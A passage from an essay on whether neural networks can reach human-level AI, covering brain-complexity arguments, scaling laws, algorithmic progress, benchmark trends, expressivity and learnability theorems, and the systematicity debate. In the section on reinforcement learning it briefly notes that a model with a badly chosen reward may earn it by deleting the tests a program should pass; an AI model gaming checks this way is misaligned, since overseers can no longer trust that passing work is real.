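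Research on the nematode worm provides good evidence for this. Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin pointed out in *Communications of the ACM* in 2017 that scientists had essentially finished mapping the worm's nervous system by 2006 and had still learned little about how its simple brain works.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil argued that the brain's design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, because it has to fit in the genome, which compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes. That is a fair point about the design, but a short description can be very hard to understand, and the genome doesn't contain what a person learns after birth. The argument points more to a fairly simple learner with a great deal of experience than to scientists soon understanding how an adult brain works.

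Bray objected in *Brain vs. Machine* that it was "fatuous" to represent a synapse, the junction between two neurons, with a single line of code, because a synapse contains many hundreds of kinds of protein. For similar reasons, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued in 2015 that Kurzweil's estimate was far too low. The branches that bring signals into a neuron also process them, so Dettmers thought one neuron resembled a small network. He concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century.

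These are strong objections to copying a brain but much weaker ones to matching what it does, because, as Carlsmith notes, the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. A calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers with far fewer operations than a person's brain performs when doing the multiplication on paper. Bray accepted this distinction. He thought people were "still in the dark ages" about reproducing a brain, but agreed that machines could match human performance on any specified intellectual task within a decade.

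The complexity brake has held up as a claim about neuroscience, since nobody can yet explain how a brain produces thought. It mattered less to AI than Allen and Greaves expected. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways their argument gives for getting the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Developers have made their progress by building from scratch, which did not require understanding the brain first. Kurzweil was wrong about where the software would come from. Bray's estimate of a decade was too short, but Kurzweil's date for the Turing test may still prove right, because language models already pass short versions of it.

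Bray also wrote that until people could install "something equivalent to development and learning", any network they built would be "just another electric doll". Developers later found an equivalent to learning, which supplied most of the missing program.

### Training as the source of the program

In the 1990s, Moravec noticed that as computers got faster, programs for reading text and recognising speech had begun to learn most of their content from examples. He predicted that big computers at a factory would process large sets of training data, and that the manufacturer would copy the results into many robots with smaller computers. Apart from the robots, this is close to how companies now produce and distribute language models.

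In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from 70 years of such cases. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Eventually a more general method that can use more computation does better. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Go programmers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, and succeeded only when they combined search with learning from self-play. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers prefer the approach that loses.

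Sutton oversimplifies when he presents Deep Blue as a victory for search over human knowledge, because Hsu's team had put chess knowledge ahead of speed for the 1997 match. Vision networks also keep some built-in knowledge, as Sutton mentions. They use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights across an image, so a network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the image.

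Sutton argues for methods that keep improving as computation grows, namely search and learning. He doesn't argue that computation is enough by itself. The supercomputer that tries only negative numbers for x + 2 = 5 uses neither method well, and a faster one still wouldn't find the answer.

Learning also avoids the blind search that makes AIXI hopeless. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with a billion weights would have 2^1,000,000,000 possible settings. Training doesn't have to try them all, because the slope of the error shows which way to move each weight. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns computation and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make".

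Finding this software takes a lot of computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A forecast based only on the brain's speed leaves out the computation needed for training. A machine running at Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest today.

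### What a scaling law predicts

How much a network improves with more computation is surprisingly regular. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average over all tokens in that text of the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always had to choose among ten equally likely tokens would have a loss of about 2.3.

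E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, because each weight is used in about two operations to predict a token and another four to work out how the weight should change.

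The original constants were wrong, although papers such as *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) still quote them. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the results. (Chinchilla is the model that Hoffmann's team trained using its findings.) The precision Hoffmann's team claimed would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but the team had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

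For a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, the size term is 482.01 / 1,000,000,000^0.3478 ≈ 0.357, and the data term is 2085.43 / 20,000,000,000^0.3658 ≈ 0.356. Adding E to these terms gives a loss of 2.530. Making the model ten times larger divides the size term by 10^0.3478, or about 2.23, and does not change the data term. Using ten times as much data as well divides the data term by about 2.32.

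| Weights | Tokens | Training operations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.333 |
| 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.290 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.131 |
| Unlimited | 20 billion | Unlimited | 2.173 |

Even an infinitely large model trained on 20 billion tokens would have a higher loss than a model of 10 billion weights trained on 200 billion. Ten times the compute lowers the loss further if developers split it between model size and data than if they use it all for size. The corrected constants imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which agrees with the results of the other two methods that Hoffmann's team used.

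Increasing compute brings diminishing returns. The first hundredfold increase, with model size and data each growing tenfold, lowers the loss by 0.40, and the next would lower it by only 0.18. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, each hundredfold increase takes a little under three years.

Other researchers disagree about how far to trust such formulas. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that small choices in set-up and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the practical advice about balancing size and data holds under many such changes. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a newer formula. When fitted to a partial selection of training runs, it had about a sixth of the older formula's error far outside the fitted range, but the two did almost equally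 well when fitted to the full set. The broad pattern looks solid, but forecasts far beyond existing models are less reliable.

The law predicts loss, but people want models for their skills. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a hard multiplication, and a model that used to have a loss of 5 on those tokens learns to get them all right. Its average loss falls by only 0.00005, too little to notice on a graph, although the model has gained a useful skill. Better guesses about punctuation could reduce the loss by more. Developers therefore can't use the formula to predict which skills their next model will have, and diminishing returns in loss don't necessarily mean diminishing returns in usefulness.

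### What compute needs beside it

The formula includes the amount of training data, but it assumes that the model reads each piece of text only once. Researchers had to add two more constants to cover models that read the same text repeatedly. So a developer who runs out of new text can't count on the improvement that the original formula predicts.

The switch to learning from raw text had already removed one limit on data. In 2017, Dubhashi and Lappin called the chance of superintelligence "exceedingly small" for the foreseeable future. One of their main reasons was that almost all recent advances at the time needed labelled examples, such as photographs that people had tagged with their contents, and most data has no labels. Training on raw text has weakened that reason, because a model that predicts text uses the next token as the label.

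Algorithms have also improved, and their contribution is hard to separate from that of compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training compute for language models had grown about ten-millionfold in a decade, and that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If both estimates are right, compute supplied about 60% of the progress and algorithms about 40%, measured in factors of ten.

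Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the factor of 22,000. They removed known improvements from a small model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, and that includes the switch to the transformer (the design nearly all language models now use). Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

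Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in order and carries forward a summary. In Gundlach's experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When the team extended the trend to the larger models of 2023, they could account for a total 3,360-fold saving in compute. Measured in factors of ten, 88% of this saving comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

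The extrapolation is long, because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million weights. If it holds, better algorithms and more compute partly explain the same progress, because the transformer would have helped little on the computers of the 1990s, and LSTMs would waste most of a modern data centre's computing power. Compute would then have been necessary for much of the progress, but not sufficient.

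Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a finding by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance fell by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about thirteenfold a year. Chips did not get cheaper nearly that fast, so better algorithms and training methods probably account for much of the fall, and competition between sellers may account for some. The fall in cost is compatible with Gundlach's result, since developers can use a very large model to help train a small, cheap one, and the savings still depend on somebody having paid for the large one.

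Reinforcement learning needs a reward that measures what people want. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes many attempts, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, training has no successful steps to reinforce, and extra compute achieves little. If the reward is badly chosen, the model may learn to earn it without doing the task, for example by deleting the tests a program is supposed to pass. For a request like "Customers keep leaving, do something about it," nobody has a program that can score an answer in seconds, so developers have to use human judgement, real-world results that arrive slowly, or another model's ratings.

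The remaining ingredient is time to reason when someone uses the model. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token, so one with 10 billion weights uses 2 × 10^12 operations on an answer of 100 tokens. If it writes 9,900 tokens of working first, it uses a hundred times as many, with no change to the weights. The working also allows more steps in sequence. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100, so 10,000 tokens that build on one another allow a sequence of up to a million layers.

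A model that can't use extra time to reason gains little from it, like a dog given a thousand years to think. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to use that time well. If a model tends to succeed when it checks its results or abandons a failing method, training makes those habits more common.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the combined effect of all this with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Not all models have been tested on the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI uses the available results to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The units are arbitrary. On the current scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

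The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The best score among models not trained to do this rose more slowly, by about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Two comparisons in Epoch AI's data suggest that reasoning caused part of the difference. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, about five points below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base network as V3, which it had released a month before. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the older rate, without a larger network.

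These comparisons make the timing look clearer than it is. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that progress sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year, but dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Developers were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning at the same time, so the trend doesn't show the effect of that training separately from the effect of extra thinking time.

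Whether AI progress appears to have sped up also depends on the test. In a 2026 report, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. One possible reason is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task. If so, progress depends partly on where developers can supply a reward. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

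The index has kept rising in 2026. In mid-September Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The top score was in line with the trend since 2024. The index is based on benchmarks, however, and a model can gain many points on it without improving as much at real work.

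## What neural networks can represent and learn in principle

A neural network can solve a problem only if some setting of its weights gives good answers, training can find such a setting, and somebody has the data and computing power that training takes. People arguing for or against networks often prove one of these conditions and then assume another.

A neural network can represent some functions that it almost certainly cannot learn from examples. One example is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file into a short code that looks random. Any phone can compute this code in an instant, and an engineer could in principle set a network's weights by hand to compute it too. But cryptographers design these functions to have no pattern that anyone can exploit, so training a network on millions of files and their codes would almost certainly not help it predict the code for a new file.

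### Does a suitable network exist?

The simplest neural networks have only one layer of adjustable weights, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that there are many functions these networks cannot compute. One well-known example is exclusive-or, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way.

Suppose a single unit multiplies the two inputs by weights a and b, adds a constant c, and turns the light on if the result is positive. The light should be off when both inputs are 0, so c cannot be positive. It should be on when only one input is 1, so a + c and b + c must both be positive. Adding these gives a + b + 2c > 0, so a + b + c is greater than −c, which is at least 0. The unit therefore turns the light on when both inputs are 1, although the light should be off.

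Two extra units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. Each of them calculates a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on 0 if it is not. (Engineers call this a ReLU, and it is among the commonest units in modern networks.)

| x | y | Unit A: max(0, x + y) | Unit B: max(0, x + y − 1) | Output: A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
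| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

*Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a set of lecture notes, proves that networks of ReLUs can compute every function that takes a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. One way to build such a network uses a separate unit for every combination of inputs that should give a yes. With 100 inputs there are about 10^30 combinations, so a network built this way can be as impractical as Block's table of conversations.

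For inputs that vary continuously, the main result is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved early versions. It concerns networks with one layer of k units between the inputs and the output, which compute

N(x) = Σ β_j × σ(w_j · x − θ_j), summed over the units j = 1 to k.

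Here x is the list of inputs, w_j is the list of weights that unit j applies to them, θ_j is the unit's threshold, and β_j is the unit's weight in the output. Each unit applies the activation function σ, such as ReLU, to its sum.

In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) found exactly which activation functions let a network approximate any continuous function. If σ is continuous except for isolated jumps, and bounded on every finite interval, then it has this property if and only if it is not a polynomial. The property means that for every continuous function f, every closed and bounded set K of inputs, and every error ε > 0, there are a number of units k and values of β, w and θ for which |f(x) − N(x)| < ε everywhere in K.

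A polynomial σ fails because adding units doesn't raise the degree of the output. If σ(z) = z², even the sum of a billion units is a polynomial of degree two or less, so it can't follow a curve with many bends. Leaving out the thresholds can also limit a network. Leshno and colleagues point out that if σ is the sine function and there are no thresholds, changing the sign of the input always changes the sign of the output. The network then can't approximate a cosine, whose value stays the same when the input changes sign.

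Approximating a function with a staircase gives a rough idea of why the theorem is true. If a function has one input between 0 and 1 and its slope is never steeper than 1, fifty flat steps can stay within 0.01 of it. Each step is 0.02 wide and set to the function's value at the step's midpoint, and a network can make each one with a unit or two. With ten inputs, the same method needs a box for every combination of steps, for a total of 50^10, or about 10^17. Some functions of many inputs need far fewer units, but the theorem puts no limit on the number.

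The universal approximation theorem gives no method for finding the weights, and it guarantees accuracy only on a bounded set of inputs, K. A ReLU network that closely matches x² between −1 and 1 might continue as a straight line with slope 2 beyond x = 1. At x = 10 it would then give 19 instead of 100.

Hornik and colleagues concluded that the successes of networks were "not just flukes" but reflected this general ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that polynomials have the same ability if their degree can be as high as necessary. Nobody has built a good chatbot by fitting a polynomial to text, so this ability can't be the whole explanation. The 1989 paper's more useful conclusion is that if a network fails at a task of this kind, the cause must be poor learning, too few units, or inputs that don't determine the answer.

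### Networks as general computers

The universal approximation theorem applies to inputs of a fixed size, but a person can read a text of any length and think about it for as long as necessary. The standard of comparison for such tasks is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Turing machines can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can, and a system that can simulate every Turing machine is called Turing-complete.

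In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network, which feeds its own output back in at the next step, can simulate any Turing machine. But their network stores the machine's entire tape in the digits of its numbers. For example, a tape reading 0110 might become the binary fraction 0.0110. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that the number of digits must therefore grow with the machine's memory. One megabyte of memory would require about eight million binary digits, while the chips that run networks commonly use 16 per number.

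A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence if it has to answer immediately. Suppose it is given a list of direct roads between towns and asked whether a driver can get from one town to another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives reasons to think that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can answer this immediately for maps of every size, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

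A transformer that writes out its working can follow the roads one at a time, and how much this helps depends on how much it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what a transformer can solve, while a number proportional to the length itself adds a good deal. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites the further result that if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in time that grows the same way.

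A transformer with no limit on its steps can be Turing-complete without storing its memory in the digits of a number. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves this for a transformer with fixed weights and precision. Its context window, the stretch of text it can refer back to, has to grow with the memory of the machine it simulates, but not with the running time. A program that takes a billion steps and uses a thousand cells of memory needs a window of roughly a thousand tokens. One such transformer can run any program, because the program can be part of the prompt.

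*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that a transformer with fixed precision cannot be Turing-complete because it runs out of precision as well as memory on long inputs. The two results probably rest on different definitions of a transformer, since the positive proof uses one that looks back only at fixed distances and so never divides its attention over a growing text. The dispute matters little for real machines, because even a laptop has finite memory and so isn't strictly Turing-complete.

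The amount of computation required matters more. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a construction in which one version of the network needs about √s tokens, ignoring a constant factor, to simulate each step of a machine with s cells of memory. With a million cells, each elementary step would take a thousand tokens, or five seconds at the 200 tokens a second of the H100 example. A larger network, or one that runs through its layers several times before writing each token, would need fewer tokens but would still be a very inefficient way to run a program.

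These proofs also use weights chosen by hand rather than learned through training. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* says that its positive results do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use the extra steps well.

Still, the results are enough to answer the strongest doubt about networks, that no setting of the weights could produce general intelligence. If thinking is a kind of computation, a network with enough memory and time can do it. One could reply that thinking is more than computation. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, argues that mathematicians can prove theorems that lie outside a computer's logic, and that neurons do more complex things than transistors. Neither point seems decisive. When a theorem does not follow from one set of axioms, mathematicians prove it from a stronger set, and a machine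 can use the stronger set too. The complexity of neurons, which Dettmers also stressed, means that imitating a brain takes more computation, but it does not make imitation impossible.

### Why no learner is best at everything

Whether training can find a good setting is a much harder question. One argument that it can't relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Roughly, the theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally.

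If a room has three switches, an unknown rule could determine which of their eight combinations turn on a light. A learner sees the results for seven combinations and has to guess the eighth. Exactly two rules fit those results, and they disagree about the eighth combination, so any guess is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Across all 256 possible rules, even the most sophisticated network will guess correctly half the time, the same as a coin flip.

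Now suppose that the electrician always connects the light to a single switch, either normally or upside down. Only six rules are left. If the learner tries the switches at 000, 001 and 011, each rule gives a different set of results, so these three examples are enough to predict the other five combinations. The learner does better because its assumption fits this building, not because it has become better at learning in general.

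Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias. Convolution, which treats every part of a picture alike, builds one into vision networks. This helps with photographs because objects in the world keep their shape as they move around. Nearly all mathematically possible pictures look like random pixels, and convolution would be useless for them, but hardly anyone wants to classify such pictures.

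The theorems also apply to brains. A person in the room with 256 equally likely rules would do no better than the coin, so the theorems give no reason to expect networks to fail where people succeed. They imply that a network's success depends on how well its biases fit the world. Guerzhoy (2024) notes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that people may never find good biases for training a general intelligence, but that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved that finding them is impossible.

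### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, think they have proved something close to it. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to create a human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is a form of computation, so some program behaves the way people do.
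2. Dr. Ingenia can collect perfect examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.
3. She may use any learning method, now or in the future. She only has to find, with a reasonable chance of success, a program within a given size limit that acts like a human slightly more often than chance.
4. A certain other problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, is intractable, which means that the work it takes becomes astronomical as the problem grows.
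5. A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would also provide a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.

It follows that no fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem exists.

The first three premises favor AI. If a person might do 10 of 1,000 possible things in any given situation, a program that picks at random would act like a person 1% of the time. The required margin over chance may shrink as the description of the situation gets longer, for example as 1/n² for a description of n bits. With 100-bit descriptions, a score of 1.01% would be enough.

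In the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, each item of data is a string of bits followed by a single answer bit. The task is to tell which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either a small, fast program predicts the answer bit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so it has no fast solution unless the travelling salesman problem and many related problems have one too.

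To establish the fifth premise, van Rooij and colleagues assume that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method and give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the answer bits as behaviour. They run the method many times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best. If that program clearly does better than random guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if it doesn't, very probably none exists. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts the fourth premise.

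They conclude that AI systems of the next few decades will at best be "decoys", which look human until someone tests them rigorously. They apply this conclusion to separate abilities, such as language and reasoning, as well as to the whole mind.

Guerzhoy thinks the mistake is in the fifth premise. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method could work very well on people and fail on that data. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, and computer scientists have known similar results since the 1980s.

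He shows that nothing in the mathematics depends on the examples being about people, so the same proof would imply that no network can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. A convolutional network did that successfully in 2012. The proof would even imply that no machine can learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average, although a beginner could program that in a few minutes.

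Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result understates the real difficulty, because Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and a very easy target. Guerzhoy replies that they also made the problem harder in one respect, by requiring her method to work on arbitrary data, so the result does not set a minimum difficulty for the real problem.

One possible repair to the proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that are impossible to learn from examples, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. People use pen and paper for anything complicated, and if the training data includes what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has.

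Guerzhoy's reply to the proof succeeds, and there is also evidence against the proof's conclusion. Writing text is a human behaviour. A model with the loss of 2.131 calculated earlier assigns a probability of about 12% (the geometric mean) to the token a person actually wrote next, while a random guess among 32,000 tokens would be right about 0.003% of the time. This is far better than the required "slightly better than chance". Children also learn to behave like humans within a few years, so at least one kind of learner has suitable biases, though evolution took a very long time to produce it.

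None of this proves that networks can learn everything people do, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without showing that a practical method exists. But imitating people isn't the only way to reach it. A machine that learns mathematics by trial and error, with a program that checks its answers, doesn't need to make human-like moves. Theory so far offers little guidance on the resources such learning would require, and the best evidence is the measured scaling laws.

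### Do networks think systematically?

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published an argument against connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can explain the mind. They began by observing that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Similarly, no English speaker understands one of these sentences but not the other.

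This is easy to explain for a "classical" system, which manipulates symbols by rules. It builds both thoughts from the same three symbols and the same rule for combining them, so if it can build one, it can build the other. The same explanation covers reasoning, because a rule that infers "A" from "A and B" works for any A and B, however long or strange.

A network could have a unit that represents "John loves Mary" but no way to represent "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could wire or train a network to handle both, but argued that nothing about networks guarantees it. They also argued that if a network gets its systematic behaviour by implementing symbols and rules, then the symbols and rules explain the thought and the network is only the hardware.

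Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied that a network can represent structure without containing separate symbols. In a simple version of his method, John is the pair of numbers (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1). The role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). To represent "John loves Mary", multiply each number in John by the lover pair, multiply each number in Mary by the loved-one pair, and add the results:

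- 1 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) = (4, −2)
- 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1)

"John loves Mary" is (4, −2, 3, 1), and each of the four numbers depends on both people. "Mary loves John" is (4, 2, 3, −1). Halving the sum of each pair of numbers in the first thought recovers the lover. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which are the numbers for John. A network can do all this for any names with multiplication and addition.

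Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the representation of John is not really present in those four numbers, so it can't cause anything the way a symbol in a classical machine does. In the same year, Chalmers trained a network to turn codes for active sentences into codes for passive ones without first unpacking them into words, which suggests that a code can be useful without containing the words it encodes. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that classical systems don't guarantee systematic thought either, since a programmer can easily write a rule that allows "John loves Mary" and forbids the reverse. The classical explanation works only if somebody chooses suitable rules, and a connectionist can likewise choose a suitable network and training.

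Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, gives a more recent reply based on the success of deep learning. Associationism is the old idea that people learn by gradually strengthening connections in response to feedback. Critics used to think this was too weak to explain human abilities. Rothschild argues that this objection no longer has force, because much the same kind of gradual learning from errors produces both language models and game-playing systems. But he adds that these successes depend on network designs far beyond anything the early associationists had in mind. A transformer, for instance, uses the same weights to process a word wherever it appears in a sentence, so it doesn't have to learn entirely separately about Mary as the one who loves and Mary as the one who is loved.

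Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking what explains human thought, which is a different question from what a machine can do. For a forecast of AI, it would be enough if trained networks usually turned out to be systematic, even without a guarantee. Finding out whether they do requires experiments. The argument gives a good reason to run them, since a network might do well on familiar sentences and still fail when the parts are rearranged.

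### What counts as a network alone

Many systems that people call neural networks also have other components. The programs that mastered Go combined a network with a search through possible moves. A language model can send a sum to a calculator, or a proof to a proof checker, which accepts it only if every step follows from the rules.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, variables and logic, an approach often called neurosymbolic AI. He thinks networks are good at learning patterns from large amounts of data but unreliable with abstract rules that hold for every case. On this view, a Go program with search, or a language model that runs code, is evidence for hybrids rather than for networks alone.

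The symbolic part can make arithmetic more reliable. Suppose a network multiplies ten-digit numbers and gets each of the 20 digits of the answer right 99.9% of the time. About 98% of its answers will then be completely right, but its chance of doing 100 multiplications without an error is only about 14%. A calculator makes no such errors, though the network still has to choose the right calculation and copy the numbers correctly.

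Jacob Browning, a philosopher, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, disagree with Marcus about where the symbols should come from. They argue that a network can learn to use symbols from examples, much as people learn algebra at school, so engineers don't have to build symbolic machinery into it. They also see symbols largely as a cultural invention that people use to coordinate.

The dispute is partly about words. People also need pen and paper for a long multiplication, and nobody concludes from this that the brain is unintelligent. Van Rooij and colleagues allow the same aids when they describe humans as able, in principle, to compute anything computable. A Turing machine also gets its generality from its tape, since its list of rules can be quite short. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do should therefore count the tools, because users of the system will have them too.

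It matters, though, whether the generality comes from the model or from engineers. A model that has learned when to use a calculator has learned something general, because a calculator works the same way for every user. If engineers have to build separate sets of symbols and rules for medicine, law and running a shop, much of the intelligence is theirs, and their speed will limit progress. Marcus's view would then be right in a way that affects forecasts.

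The tools also help much more with some kinds of work than with others. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct once the theorem is stated precisely, and a search program can look for a winning move because the rules define winning. If customers keep leaving a business, a database can list them and a calculator can add up the lost sales, but the network, or a person, still has to work out why they left and what would count as fixing the problem.

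## Whether trained networks handle what they were not trained on

Marcus's case for explicit symbols came partly from small experiments on what networks do outside their training data. In one from 1998, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly, but when he gave it 1111, it output 1110. A person who sees 1010 copied as 1010 and 0100 copied as 0100 can copy 1111 correctly. The network failed because each output digit had its own weights, and the last digit was 0 in every training example, so training made that digit's weights always produce 0.

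Marcus concluded that networks interpolate, meaning they do well between their training examples and fail beyond them. Chollet made a similar argument in 2017. He described a network as a smooth surface fitted to its examples, which works where they are close together and breaks down where they are sparse. He thought that handling truly new situations would also require searching through possible programs.

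LeCun objects to language models, not to neural networks in general. He thinks language models can retrieve and recombine what people have written but can't plan or solve new problems, because they learn too little from text about how the world works. He also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being right.

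"Interpolation" can't have its ordinary geometric meaning here. A flat of 80 square metres lies between flats of 70 and 90, but when each example consists of many numbers, "between" means inside the smallest shape without dents that contains all the examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun pointed out in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that new cases almost never fall inside that shape. For points scattered evenly in a ball with 100 dimensions, it takes about ten trillion examples before a new point is likely to fall inside, and a photograph has many thousands of dimensions. Networks recognise new photographs anyway, so they already extrapolate in this sense.

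The charge therefore depends on how a new case differs from the old ones. It may be

- a new instance, such as a photograph of a cat that wasn't in the training data
- a new combination of familiar parts
- a new kind of task, whose rules the solver has to work out on the spot
- a new idea, such as a proof that nobody has found before.

Nobody disputes that networks can handle new instances, at least most of the time.

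### New combinations

The best-known early test of whether networks can handle new combinations supported the critics. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) trained networks to translate simple commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Their data set, SCAN, has 20,910 commands. The best network got 99.8% right when trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest.

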